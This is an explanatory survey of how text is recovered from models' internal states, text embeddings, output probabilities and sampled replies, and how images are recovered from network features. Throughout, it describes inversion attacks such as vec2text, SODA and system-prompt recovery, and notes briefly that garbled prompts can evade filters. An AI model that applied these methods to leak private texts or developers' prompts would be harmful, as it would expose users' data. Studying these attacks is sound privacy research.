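Developers often quantize models, storing their numbers in fewer bits to save memory and time. Quantizing only the weights produces a slightly different model, which can still compute its states at higher precision. Quantizing the states is riskier for recovery, because it can make two different states identical, and no later step can separate them.

Nikolaou and colleagues repeated their collision search with quantized weights and again found no collisions. These are the smallest distances between final-layer states:

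| Model | 32-bit weights | 8-bit weights | 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.274 | 6.597 | 2.281 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 1.136 | 2.692 | 1.748 |
| Phi-4-mini-instruct | 8.780 | 20.956 | 18.368 |

The paper reports that quantization more than doubles the minimum distance, but this is true of only four of the six quantized models. The distances may also have grown just because the vectors got longer, which the comparison doesn't correct for. In a 4-bit version of the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, the closest final-layer states were 3.975 apart. SIPIT also recovered all 50 ten-token prompts tried on 4-bit versions of Mistral and Llama. Rounding the weights causes no mismatch if the attacker runs the same quantized model as the victim, which makes this recovery less surprising.

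Von Strauss rounded the stored states but not the weights. For each layer, he took the largest absolute value R of any coordinate in any state and divided the range from −R to R into evenly spaced levels, about 256 for 8 bits and 16 for 4 bits. No model had collisions at 8 bits, but at 4 bits Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had 1,713 colliding pairs, mostly in its deeper layers.

Those collisions probably occur because a few coordinates are far larger than the rest. These outliers stretch the range that the 16 levels must cover, so the steps between levels become wide and many ordinary coordinates round to the same level. A shortage of possible states can't be the cause, since 4,096 coordinates with 16 levels each allow 2^16,384 states. Von Strauss notes that outliers can widen the steps in this way, and that clipping the range or scaling each coordinate separately would reduce the effect.

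The rule about step size fits these results. With 4,096 coordinates, 8-bit rounding is safe if R is below about twice the margin, and 4-bit rounding only if R is below about an eighth of it. Von Strauss reports that the 8-bit condition is consistent with the absence of collisions at every layer, while the 4-bit condition fails in the deeper layers, where the collisions appeared. The check is approximate because the study estimated the margin as the 1st percentile of the distances between prompts and their nearest neighbors, while the guarantee depends on the true minimum distance, which is smaller.

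### Long prompts that are nearly the same

The margin looks only at the closest pair. To relate the distance between states to the difference between prompts, von Strauss also uses a co-Lipschitz constant, the smallest value of

(distance between the two states) / (number of positions at which the two prompts differ)

over all pairs of prompts of equal length. A constant of 0.1 would mean that two prompts that differ in five tokens have states at least 0.5 apart. As prompts grew from 16 to 512 tokens, the margins stayed roughly stable relative to the typical length of a state vector, while the co-Lipschitz constants fell, especially in the larger models. Von Strauss takes this as a sign that a fixed number of changed tokens moves the state less in a long prompt.

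The measurements don't quite support that reading because they come from random pairs of texts, which differ at almost every position. If the distance between their states stayed the same while the prompts grew from 16 to 512 tokens, the constant would still fall by a factor of about 32 because its denominator had grown. Measuring the effect of one changed token in a long prompt requires comparing long prompts that differ by one token.

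*Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) had already compared a sequence of n tokens with the same sequence with its last token repeated. The paper proves that the last-token states of the two sequences become arbitrarily close as n grows. The proof assumes that the model's information about relative position fades with distance.

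Attention computes weighted averages, and one more item hardly changes the average of a long list. Rounding can then erase the difference. For example, the average of 600 ones and a single zero is about 0.998. The nearest numbers that bfloat16 can store are about 0.996 and 1. Since 1 is closer, the average is rounded to 1, the same as for a list with no zero.

Barbero and colleagues measured the effect in Gemma 7B by asking it to count the ones in a string of ones, with and without an extra one at the end. At about 50 digits, the difference between the two final states was close to the limit of the number format's precision. With random digits before the final ones, the states converged more slowly. In a copying task, adding a comma after every third digit kept the states well apart.

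This is compatible with the injectivity theorem, which sets no minimum distance between states. It also helps explain why the closest pairs in Nikolaou and colleagues' collision search were mostly Python snippets with extra line breaks at the end. Barbero and colleagues analyze nearly the same case.

Near-collisions could affect a model's output, because two almost identical states will nearly always lead to the same next token. Barbero and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 for the last digit of a string of ones ending in a zero, and it started to answer "one" at a length of about 300. It was better at reporting a zero at the start of the string, which they attribute to early tokens having more routes through the layers to the final position. But its answers improved considerably when the prompt said that the digit was not necessarily a 1. The model could still use the zero at those lengths, so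 indistinguishable states cannot explain all of its errors.

A later paper, *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025), points out that the theorem covers only a repeated last token, and proves a more general continuity result for decoder-only transformers. Generalizing the theorem is difficult because changing the first token can greatly change the states just after it, where there are few other tokens to average over. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that in a one-layer transformer, when a token is repeated many times, the last state approaches the state of that token alone.

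Softmax, which turns attention scores into weights, is partly responsible for near-collisions because it gives every token some weight, however irrelevant. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) compares it with α-entmax, a replacement that can set weights to exactly zero. After six layers, the difference between a sequence and an extended version of it quickly approached zero with softmax, while α-entmax could keep the two distinct. So near-collisions are not inevitable in every network that uses attention.

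Different prompts can produce similar hidden states even when they are short. *TIDE* (2026) uses a one-billion-parameter Llama model to compare sentences that differ by a single token. For some pairs of tokens, the average distance between the hidden states stayed small through nearly all the layers and grew only in the last few. The paper attributes this to poorly trained embeddings. Its examples illustrate the problem but don't measure how common it is.

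An attacker who has the states at all positions can often avoid these problems. A prompt of 50 ones and a prompt of 51 ones may have almost the same final state, but if each digit is one token, the attacker can tell them apart by counting the states. A token that barely affects the final state of a long prompt still has a state at its own position.

### One state instead of all of them

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) trained language models to reconstruct text from the layer 15 activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They scored the results with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences two texts share, on a scale from 0 to 100. The score was 95.46 when the input included the states at all positions. When it included only the last token's state, the score was 6.47 with another copy of Llama reconstructing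 the text and 13.34 with T5-Base, a much smaller model.

One test text gave May 2, 2003 as the date of a US release. The reconstruction from all the states matched the text word for word. From the last state alone, T5-Base produced the same sentence but with the date September 23, 2003. In another example, it replaced the stadium Pizza Hut Park with the Emirates Stadium but kept the correct year.

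The last state may contain more information about the prompt than these scores show. Li and colleagues stopped training T5-Base after at most two days, before it had converged, and they think longer training might have helped. The last state alone almost surely determines the prompt, but the search is much harder because one can't check each token before guessing the next. One has to guess the whole prompt and then run the model to check it. With Llama's vocabulary, there are about 10⁵¹ possible ten-token prompts.

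*Rep2Text* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2025) did better with a method built for single states. It trains a small adapter network to convert a last-token state into several vectors that a second language model can read as if they were token embeddings. The second model then generates a reconstruction of the text. On 16-token passages from Wikipedia, the method recovered about half of the tokens. The ROUGE-1 score, a measure of word overlap from 0 to 1, was 0.64 for states from Gemma-7B and 0.48 for those from Llama-3.1-8B. The reconstructions preserved the topic much better than the exact words, and a language model acting as judge gave the Llama reconstructions 0.91 out of 1 for topic.

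Recovery got worse as passages got longer. ROUGE-1 fell from 0.60 for 8 tokens to 0.36 for 64, and was about 0.30 for 128 to 256 tokens in tests on a smaller model. Zhao and colleagues describe this as an information bottleneck, since the last state has to summarize more text. But the state has room for more than they recovered. It has 65,536 bits available, while 16 tokens need at most about 272 and 256 tokens about 4,300. Their decoder also produces one answer without checking whether it would reproduce the state, so the decline may reflect how hard the state is to decode as much as what it has lost.

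A larger decoder did not help. With states from Mistral-7B, a decoder with 72 billion parameters scored 0.51 and one with 3 billion scored 0.52, although the two decoders came from different model families.

### Text embeddings

Attackers are more likely to come across a text embedding in a search system. This is a single vector that represents a whole text, unlike the token embeddings at the input of a language model. Companies store text embeddings in databases to find texts with similar meanings, and some have assumed that the vectors don't expose the texts themselves.

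In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues tested that assumption with a method called vec2text. One model makes a first guess at the text from its embedding. The attacker embeds the guess and gives a second model the guess, its embedding, the target embedding and the difference between the two embeddings. The second model writes a corrected guess, and the attacker repeats the correction with each new guess.

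For 32-token passages embedded with GTR-base, an openly available model, the first guess was never exactly right. Fifty rounds of correction recovered 40.6% of the passages exactly. Keeping several candidate texts at each round raised this to 92%. The embeddings were the same throughout, so the early failures came from the search, not from ambiguity.

Exact recovery from OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 embeddings also fell with length, from 60.9% for passages of about 32 tokens to 8% for passages of about 81. Yet at both lengths, the reconstructed texts had embeddings almost identical to the originals, with an average cosine similarity of 0.99 (1 means the same direction). Embedding models are trained to place similar texts close together, so a text with a few wrong words can match almost perfectly. Inexact recovery can still do harm. On 32-token excerpts from clinical notes, vec2text reproduced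 only 26% of the excerpts exactly but recovered 89% of the patients' full names (fake names inserted for research).

Morris and colleagues assume that exact collisions are rare enough to ignore. *Information Leakage of Sentence Embeddings via Generative Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2025) argues instead that the map from texts to embeddings is not one-to-one, because the model pools the vectors from all positions into one. Pooling does give some different sets of vectors the same embedding, but those sets need not come from actual texts. The injectivity theorem doesn't settle the question, because it covers last-token states in decoder-only models. GTR-base is not decoder-only, and its embedding is not read from the last token.

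More recent embedding models are still vulnerable. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained vec2text for three models and tested it on texts of 60 to 80 characters. These are the shares recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces:

| Embedding model | General instructions | Health-related instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GTR-base | 11.1% | 14.8% |
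| mistral-embed | 18.5% | 31.6% |
| text-embedding-3-small | 24.5% | 47.4% |

The health-related texts may have been easier because many follow a pattern such as "What are the symptoms of...". Morris and colleagues reached 92% on the same model, GTR-base, but Elaasar and Lopes used different texts and training data, allowed at most five corrections and kept only one candidate at a time. A low recovery rate is therefore weak evidence that an embedding is safe against a more thorough attack.

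Morris and colleagues tested random noise as a defense against inversion. Adding a little to GTR-base embeddings cut the BLEU score of the reconstructions to 13% of its original value, while search quality fell by only 2%. They recommend this defense only against naive attacks. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) describes a more sophisticated attack that first trains a model to remove the noise and then inverts the cleaned embedding.

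In *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025) found that rounding embeddings to 8 bits made vec2text much less effective while preserving search quality. They used inversion models that Morris and colleagues had released, trained on unrounded embeddings. If the rounded embeddings are still distinct, as the rounded hidden states were in von Strauss's 8-bit test, an attacker who trained a model on them might recover much of the text that rounding seemed to protect.

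Newer attacks also need less preparation. Vec2text requires training a separate inversion model on millions of texts for each embedding model. The method in *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) needs no such training and recovers the main content of a text, though not necessarily its wording. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes two other such attacks. ALGEN (2025) uses a small number of leaked vectors to learn a linear map from the victim's embeddings to the attacker's own. Zero2Text (2026) needs no leaked data. A language model proposes sentences, and the attacker queries the victim's embedding model to learn which have embeddings closest to the target. All the reconstruction attacks that *Embedding Inference Attack* surveys require either access to the embedding model or a set of texts paired with their embeddings.

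## Recovering a prompt from what the model outputs

Someone who uses a language model over the internet rarely sees its hidden states. They may see the probability of every possible next token, the probabilities of a few likely tokens, or only the generated text. The model computes all of these from the last-token state, so none of them can contain more information about the prompt than that state does.

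### From probabilities to the hidden state

The complete list of next-token probabilities loses almost nothing. To produce it, the model multiplies its final hidden state h, a vector of D numbers, by the unembedding matrix, which has one row wᵢ for each token in the vocabulary. The logit of token i is wᵢ · h. Softmax hides a constant shared by all the logits, but that constant cancels when we compare two tokens:

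log pᵢ − log pⱼ = (wᵢ − wⱼ) · h

*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) recovers the hidden state h from differences in log-probability between tokens. The method takes one token j as a reference and subtracts its log-probability from those of D other tokens. This gives D linear equations in the D unknown coordinates of h, which have exactly one solution if the matrix with rows wᵢ − wⱼ has full rank, meaning that no row is a linear combination of the others. An observer can then solve for h using the unembedding matrix. Without that matrix, the observer still has h up to an invertible linear map, so different hidden states remain distinguishable.

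For example, suppose D is 2 and four tokens have the rows (1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 0) and (0, 0). The state (3, 5) then has logits 3, 5, 6 and 0. With the last token as reference, the first two tokens give differences of 3 and 5, which are the two coordinates of the state. The first and third tokens give 3 and 6, which both depend only on the first coordinate, so the second coordinate could be anything.

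Nazir and colleagues had a milder version of this problem. Their method worked less well with the first D tokens in the vocabulary, probably because some of those tokens have nearly dependent rows, so they used D + 100 random tokens instead. For Llama 2 7B, which has 4,096 coordinates and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, this means using about an eighth of the probabilities.

Since different prompts almost surely have different final states, the full list of probabilities almost surely determines the prompt too. Much of the evidence about the prompt is in the probabilities of unlikely tokens. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) replaced one word near the start of each of 100 Wikipedia texts with a synonym and measured how much the model's later predictions changed. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions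 differ. It depends mostly on the likely tokens and could fall to zero far from the swapped word, but many of the bits that store the probabilities still differed there.

### Trained inverters

To turn probabilities back into prompts, Morris and colleagues trained T5, a small text-to-text model, on 2.33 million prompts paired with the probabilities they produce. Nazir and colleagues also trained T5, but on the compressed probabilities. Compression left room for the probabilities at many successive output tokens instead of just one. They call their method PILS, for prompt inversion from logprob sequences. These are the shares of held-out prompts that each method recovered exactly:

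| Method | Output positions used | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | 1 | 26.6% | 23.4% |
| PILS | 1 | 27.0% | 24.3% |
| PILS | 16 | 44.7% | 40.5% |
| PILS | 32 (trained on 16) | 51.2% | 45.4% |
| PILS | 64 (trained on 32) | not reported | 51.1% |

On programming prompts, which differ from the training data, PILS recovered 60.5% of the prompts given to the chat model, while the older method recovered 8.2%. On a set of conversational prompts, PILS recovered 13.0% and the older method 6.6%.

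With one output position, the two methods do about equally well, so the improvement comes from the extra positions. These make the prompt easier to decode. Base models tend to repeat their prompts and chat models tend to paraphrase them, so a word that is hard to decode from the first list of probabilities may become obvious later. In one example, the inverter could recover "afraid" only once the model's reply had reached "fear". In principle, the extra positions add no information, because the first list almost surely determines the prompt. The prompt then determines all the later outputs, since the model always chose its most probable token.

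A trained inverter estimates the probability of each prompt x given the output v. By Bayes' rule,

p(x | v) ∝ p(x) · p(v | x)

If v is the full list of probabilities, p(v | x) is 1 if prompt x produces v and 0 otherwise. A perfect inverter would need the prior p(x) only if several prompts produced v. Real inverters cannot work out exactly which prompts do, so they also rely on the prior to fill in what they fail to decode. One of Morris and colleagues' test prompts was a question about whether John Steinbeck won the Nobel Prize in the year he published *Of Mice and Men*, 1937. The inverter returned a similar question about J. D. Salinger, *The Catcher in the Rye* and the Pulitzer Prize. It gave the correct publication year for Salinger's book, 1951, presumably because T5 had learned it in training. The model's next-token probabilities had favored neither title.

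An experiment in Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025), *GPT, But Backwards*, shows how much the prior can matter. The researchers trained T5 inverters on 25-token outputs from TinyStories-33M, a small model of children's stories. An inverter trained and tested on prompts from such stories recovered 29.4% of them exactly. One trained and tested on random strings of tokens recovered 0.5%. Both saw the same number of output tokens and the same number of training examples, but random strings are all equally likely, so learning what prompts usually look like is no help. (The model's replies to stories may also reveal more about the prompt, so the prior may not explain the whole gap.)

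If several prompts really do fit an output, the inverter will pick the most common one and be wrong whenever somebody used another.

### What is lost when the model picks a token

An observer who sees only the most probable token is missing most of the information in the logits. That token depends only on which logit is largest, so logits of (3, 1, 0) and (9, 2, 8) both select the first token.

TinyStories-33M has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are 50,257³ (about 1.27 × 10¹⁴) possible three-token prompts. There are only 50,257 possible next tokens, so one output token leaves about 2.5 billion candidate prompts on average. A random three-token prompt has about 47 bits of entropy, and one output token can remove at most 16.

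Once the observer sees three output tokens, there are as many possible outputs as prompts, so different prompts no longer have to share an output. But many prompts still lead to the same common phrases, so the observer needs a longer text to identify the prompt.

### Searching with partial outputs

Skapars and colleagues measured how the answer changes as the observer sees less. Their search method, SODA (Sparse One-hot Discrete Adam), needs the model's weights and the length of the prompt. It works as follows:

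1. Fill each position of the prompt with an equal blend of all the tokens in the vocabulary.
2. Run the blends through the model and measure how far the result is from the observed output.
3. Use the gradient to adjust the blends so that the mismatch shrinks.
4. Take the token with the most weight at each position and run that actual prompt. Stop if it reproduces the output, and otherwise return to step 2.

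SODA also resets its optimizer regularly and sometimes starts again from random blends, which helps it out of dead ends.

When only the output text is available, the mismatch at each position is the probability of the model's most likely token minus the probability of the observed token. The total mismatch is zero for every prompt that would make the model write this text, so the search can't use it to distinguish the original prompt from the others.

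The researchers tested SODA on random prompts of one to three tokens, with 1,000 steps for each. These are the percentages it recovered exactly:

| Seen at each output position | 1 position | 10 positions | 100 positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen token only | 0.7 | 9.1 | 16.7 |
| Token and top logit | 1.6 | 26.1 | 69.0 |
| Token and top 10 logits | 34.7 | 86.2 | 89.3 |
| Token and top 100 logits | 91.8 | 97.2 | 93.3 |
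| All 50,257 logits | 99.9 | 98.0 | 94.1 |

SODA recovered prompts nearly as well from a hundred logits at one position, 0.2% of the total, as from all of them. Morris and colleagues' inverter did poorly until it had almost the whole distribution, but the two results don't necessarily conflict. Morris and colleagues replaced the missing probabilities with average values and gave the result to a network trained on complete lists, whereas SODA compares only the logits it has. SODA's prompts were also much shorter, and identifying three tokens takes far less information than identifying a long question.

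In the bottom row, recovery falls from 99.9% to 94.1% as the observer sees more output. Extra output cannot make a unique answer ambiguous, so the drop must come from the search, which had the same 1,000 steps for a more complicated target.

### Wrong prompts and missing prompts

When SODA fails, either it has found a different prompt that fits or it has found no prompt that fits. Skapars and colleagues counted how often a fitting prompt was the wrong one. The figures for text alone are:

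| Output tokens seen | 1 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts recovered exactly | 0.7% | 5.7% | 9.1% | 14.8% | 16.5% | 16.7% |
| Fitting prompts that were wrong | 98.2% | 78.6% | 48.8% | 15.0% | 0% | 0% |

Together, the two rows imply that with one output token, SODA found a fitting prompt roughly 40% of the time, but nearly always the wrong one, as expected from the count. With 100 output tokens, it found a fitting prompt only 16.7% of the time, but always the right one. If many of these longer texts had fit several prompts, the search should sometimes have found a wrong one. So most of the failures with long texts are probably failures of the search, though the recovery rate alone might suggest that the texts are highly ambiguous.

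Logits remove the ambiguity with far fewer output tokens. When one token and its logit were known, 78.6% of the prompts that fit were wrong, but none were wrong when two tokens and their logits, or the top two logits for a single token, were known.

Longer prompts separate uniqueness from search even more clearly. Skapars and colleagues gave SODA all the logits at one position and up to 100,000 steps. It recovered these percentages of random prompts:

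| Prompt length in tokens | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M | 100.0 | 98.5 | 86.7 | 66.0 | 34.6 | 13.6 |
| GPT-2 Small | 99.3 | 93.7 | 29.4 | 12.9 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 93.8 | 42.4 | 2.9 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Nothing suggests that ten-token prompts have become ambiguous. Specifying a random ten-token prompt takes about 156 bits, and the final state of TinyStories-33M, which has 768 numbers of 32 bits each, can hold more than 24,000 bits. But there are about 10⁴⁷ such prompts, and SODA tests at most 100,000 of them. SIPIT avoids this problem by confirming one token at a time, while SODA can compare only the final output and must get every token right at once.

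Given the same logits, SODA recovered 79.5% of random prompts one to ten tokens long, compared with 19.7% for the next-best search and 3.9% for a trained T5 inverter. SODA did better on ordinary text, recovering 95.7% of prompts taken from children's stories and 87.6% of those from Reddit. With 100 restarts, it recovered a few prompts as long as 17 tokens.

If somebody publishes an offensive text and claims that a company's model wrote it, the company could use SODA to look for a prompt that produces the text. Skapars and colleagues note that a failed search is ambiguous, since the prompt may not exist, it may have a different length, or the search may have missed it. They also argue that because SODA finds about 90% of random four-token prompts within 1,000 steps, a failure gives 90% confidence that no four-token prompt produced the output. That does not follow, because the confidence also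 depends on how likely such a prompt was before the search. An investigator who was 90% sure beforehand that one existed should still think it about 47% likely after the search fails.

### Sampled text

SODA's text-only tests assume that the model always picks its most probable token. Most chatbots sample instead, so the same prompt can produce different replies. In *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024) asked Llama 2 Chat three times which of solar energy, wind energy and coal is nonrenewable. The model answered coal each time, but in different words, and once called it option D, though the question had only three unlettered options.

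When a model samples its output, one prompt can produce many texts, and many prompts can produce the same text. Pure sampling can in principle produce any text from any prompt, so the strict preimage of a reply, the set of prompts that could have produced it, contains every prompt and is useless as evidence. Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026), in *PTP*, instead define the preimage as the prompts whose outputs match the reply to within a tolerance ε, judged by some measure such as word overlap. The number of candidates then depends on the tolerance and the measure as well as on the model.

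Several replies to the same prompt narrow down what the prompt could be. Suppose prompt A produces "Yes" 60% of the time and "No" otherwise, while prompt B produces "Yes" 40% of the time. One "Yes" favors A by only 1.5 to 1, but 38 "Yes" replies and 26 "No" replies together favor A by 1.5¹², or about 130 to 1. With enough replies, an observer could estimate the probabilities themselves, which almost surely differ between prompts.

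Zhang and colleagues trained a T5 inverter called output2prompt on 64 sampled replies per prompt. It recovered 21.1% of prompts exactly for Llama 2 Chat and 41.0% for the base model. Going from 64 replies to 256 barely helped, although the extra replies contain more evidence, so the limit at that point seems to be the inverter. PILS's most striking improvement, from 17% to 60% on programming prompts, is measured against output2prompt, which does not use probabilities.

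Comparing replies to the same prompt also helps separate what came from the prompt from what came from chance. *Reverse Prompt Engineering* (Li and Klabjan, 2024) uses GPT-3.5, without special training, to infer a prompt from its replies. Given one reply about start-up ideas, the model produced a prompt that mentioned customer service, data analytics and cybersecurity, none of which were in the original. Given five replies, it left out customer service and data analytics and recovered more of the original prompt.

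### A single reply

Often only one reply is available. Morris and colleagues trained an inverter for this case, and it recovered no prompts exactly. Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, did better by reusing the target model as part of the inverter. A trained encoder converts the reply into vectors that the unchanged model reads in place of token embeddings, and the model then writes a guess at the prompt. The researchers first train the encoder to produce similar vectors for different replies to the same prompt, so that it ignores some of the randomness of sampling. They then train it on replies paired with their prompts.

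This method recovered 10.43% of user prompts exactly from one reply by Llama 2 Chat, on average over eight datasets, compared with 3.99% for output2prompt. It recovered only 0.40% of system prompts, the instructions that a developer places before the user's message, exactly, even with eight replies. But GPT-4o scored the recovered system prompts 94.20 out of 100 for how well they matched the originals. That may be enough for someone who wants to copy an app, since any prompt that makes the model behave the same way will do.

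Ye and colleagues argue that a language model already contains an inverse mapping from replies to prompts. Their evidence is that GPT-2 becomes worse at predicting a prompt from its reply when they alter some of the reply's words. This shows that the model has learned which prompts tend to go with which replies, but not that each reply has only one prompt. They give the example of "3-1" and "1+1", which both equal "2". A model that answers correctly and briefly must give the same reply to each, so no inverter can tell from the reply which prompt somebody typed.

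A newer method appears to do far better. Suhail and colleagues train a model to predict text backwards, one token at a time, so that, given a reply, it can generate the prompt that came before it. They report an exact-match score of 64.77% from single replies by the chat version of Qwen3-0.6B. This is probably not the share of prompts recovered in full, because the average token F1 they report is lower, at 63.64%. A fully recovered prompt has a token F1 of 100%, so the average can't be lower than the share of full recoveries. The exact-match score may instead count matching tokens, in which case it isn't comparable with the other figures here.

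The inverter can also propose several prompts for one reply. For a reply about learning competitors' pricing strategies, it produced seven, including the original, "How to reach out to competitors to find their pricing strategies?" Another was about what tactics a company could use to reach out to competitors and find out their pricing strategy, and it could easily have led to the same reply. A third, about marketing strategies for attracting clients, seems a much poorer fit. The reply alone gives little reason to prefer the original to a close paraphrase.

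### Garbled prompts that work

Some prompts that fit an output look very different from the original. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) sampled 100 replies from Vicuna, an open chat model, to the same prompt, then searched for the prompt that made those replies most likely. The search started from GPT-4's guess at the prompt and swapped tokens one at a time. For "Name two ways to aerate soil.", it found "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno".

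The researchers measured the KL divergence of each version's replies from the original's. It was 3.7 for the garbled prompt and 19.4 for GPT-4's readable guess, "How can I aerate soil in my garden?" With natural logarithms, a reply to the original prompt is typically about 40 times as likely under the original as under the garbled version, and hundreds of millions of times as likely as under GPT-4's guess. One reason may be that the garbled prompt keeps a version of "two ways", which GPT-4's guess leaves out.

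Across 100 prompts, the search beat GPT-4's guess 92% of the time. Many of the garbled prompts also worked on other models. When the researchers gave the 100 garbled prompts to Gemini Pro, GPT-4 rated 75 of the replies as faithful answers to the original prompts. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) notes that such prompts can work even on models much larger than the one used to find them.

These are near misses, not exact collisions. The original prompt has a divergence of zero, so a search that reached it would have chosen it. But an investigator with only the replies doesn't know the original, and the garbled version may explain the replies better than any readable prompt the investigator has tried. The main reason to reject it is that people rarely type such things. That is usually a good reason, but not when the investigator is looking for a prompt that someone designed to get past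 a filter.

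## Different images with the same internal representation

A color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. An image classifier, a network that labels the object in a picture, reduces this list to one score per class, often for 1,000 classes. If each pixel value takes 8 bits and each score takes 32, the image can hold about 1.2 million bits and the scores only 32,000, so on average more than 2^1,170,000 possible images share each possible set of scores.

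The injectivity proof for language models relied on there being finitely many prompts. Researchers usually treat images as continuous, because pixel values can change in very small steps, and no continuous map from 150,528 dimensions to 1,000 is injective. Training also tends to make different images share a representation, because developers train classifiers to be invariant to changes such as lighting, so that a dog gets the same label in sun and in shade.

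### Steps that merge images

Max pooling keeps only the largest value in a small neighborhood, so it outputs 7 for an image of two pixels with brightness 3 and 7. It also outputs 7 for (7, 3), (7, 7) and (0, 7). ReLU can also give different images the same output. A filter that subtracts the second pixel from the first gives −4 for (3, 7) and −7 for (2, 9), and ReLU turns both negative numbers into 0.

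A second filter that subtracts the first pixel from the second gives 4 and 7 for the same two images, and ReLU leaves both values unchanged. A layer with many filters can therefore be injective even though it uses ReLU.

Different images can also become identical before they reach the network. Many vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, first shrink the picture to a standard size. If the resizing averages pairs of pixels, (3, 7) and (5, 5) both become 5. In *Certified Interface Aliases*, Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) looked for patterns that vanish completely in the integer arithmetic of real resizing software. When bicubic resizing, a common method, halves an image, one such pattern adds 1, −3, 3 and −1 to four neighboring columns of pixels. Multiples of the pattern also vanish, so the researchers could make the pattern strong enough to draw a visible mark.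 In one pair of images, one has three marks and the other has two, but the resized versions are identical in every bit.

They made 45 such pairs for three models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, LLaVA-1.5-7B and VisualPRM-8B, and in every pair the two images had the same internal representation. None of the 147 control attempts produced a match. Given one image from such a pair, a model can't do better than chance at telling which one it has, however long it reasons. To tell them apart, it would need a new crop of the original at higher resolution.

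Such collisions are probably rare in ordinary use. In the 20 resizing setups the researchers checked, the construction worked only when the image shrank by a whole-number factor, and some models don't shrink images at all. Even after resizing 200 benchmark images to suit the method, they got only 48 colliding pairs, and the marks were clearly legible in 8.

### Searching for an image that fits

Inside the network, exact collisions are harder to construct, so researchers usually search for images that come close. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, set out the standard method. Let Φ(x) be the activations that image x produces at some layer, and Φ₀ the activations of the photograph to be recovered. The method looks for the x that minimizes

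‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖² + λR(x)

The first term measures the mismatch between the activations. R(x) penalizes images that look unnatural, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. Mahendran and Vedaldi used one penalty that keeps pixel values in a normal range and another that grows with the differences between neighboring pixels. The search starts from random noise and changes the pixels by gradient descent while the network stays fixed.

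The first term alone cannot distinguish between images in the same preimage, so the result depends on the penalty. Suppose max pooling has output 7 for a two-pixel image. If the penalty is the squared difference between the pixels, the search returns (7, 7). If the penalty is lower for darker images, the search returns something close to (7, 0) or (0, 7). All of these fit the output, but the original may have been (3, 7).

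The same thing happened at full scale. Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted each layer of a version of AlexNet, an early image classifier, for 100 photographs. The early layers determined the photograph almost completely, and reconstructions stayed faithful but grew fuzzier through the middle of the network. Reconstructions from the last layers contained recognizable parts in the wrong places. For a photograph of a flamingo, they showed several copies of the bird, or of its parts, at different positions and sizes.

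With a strong penalty, the average error at the final layer was 8.5% of the typical distance between the activations of different photographs. A penalty a hundred times weaker cut the error to 5.3%. Mahendran and Vedaldi report that considerably weakening the penalty produced images that matched the activations very accurately but barely resembled natural images. So the flamingo is recognizable partly because the penalty excluded other images that fit at least as well. At the first layer, the strong penalty raised the error from 10% to 41%, presumably because that layer preserves fine detail that the penalty smooths away.

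In *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, a longer version of the work, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016) defend the penalty on the grounds that networks are meant for natural images, so their behavior on other images is of less interest. Using the penalty is reasonable if the aim is to see what the network extracts from photographs, but it is a poor way to find out everything the network ignores. They also note that different random starts give different reconstructions partly because gradient descent finds only local solutions, so the variety among reconstructions does not reflect invariance alone.

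### Detail that the inverter supplies

Searching for an image that matches given activations takes time for every image. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, instead trained a second network to turn activations back into pictures. This network recovered colors and rough contours even from the predicted class probabilities.

Inverters trained to minimize squared error tend to produce blurry pictures. Perera, Merlos and colleagues (2026) explain in *Conditioning Source and Velocity* that such an inverter returns roughly the average of all the images with the same features. The average may not have those features itself. For example, max pooling turns both (3, 7) and (7, 3) into 7. If the two are equally likely, the best guess by squared error is (5, 5), which max pooling turns into 5.

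Newer inverters avoid the blur by generating one sharp candidate. *FeatInv* (2025) uses the features to steer a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture step by step. Deeper layers of an encoder keep an image's meaning but lose its appearance and layout, so *Generation as Reverse Encoding* (2026) works backwards through the encoder in stages and generates the missing detail at each one. Perera and colleagues first estimate the center and spread of the images that could have produced the features, then draw a sample and refine it. In tests on five networks, including the recent DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, their method beat earlier ones on standard measures of perceptual quality.

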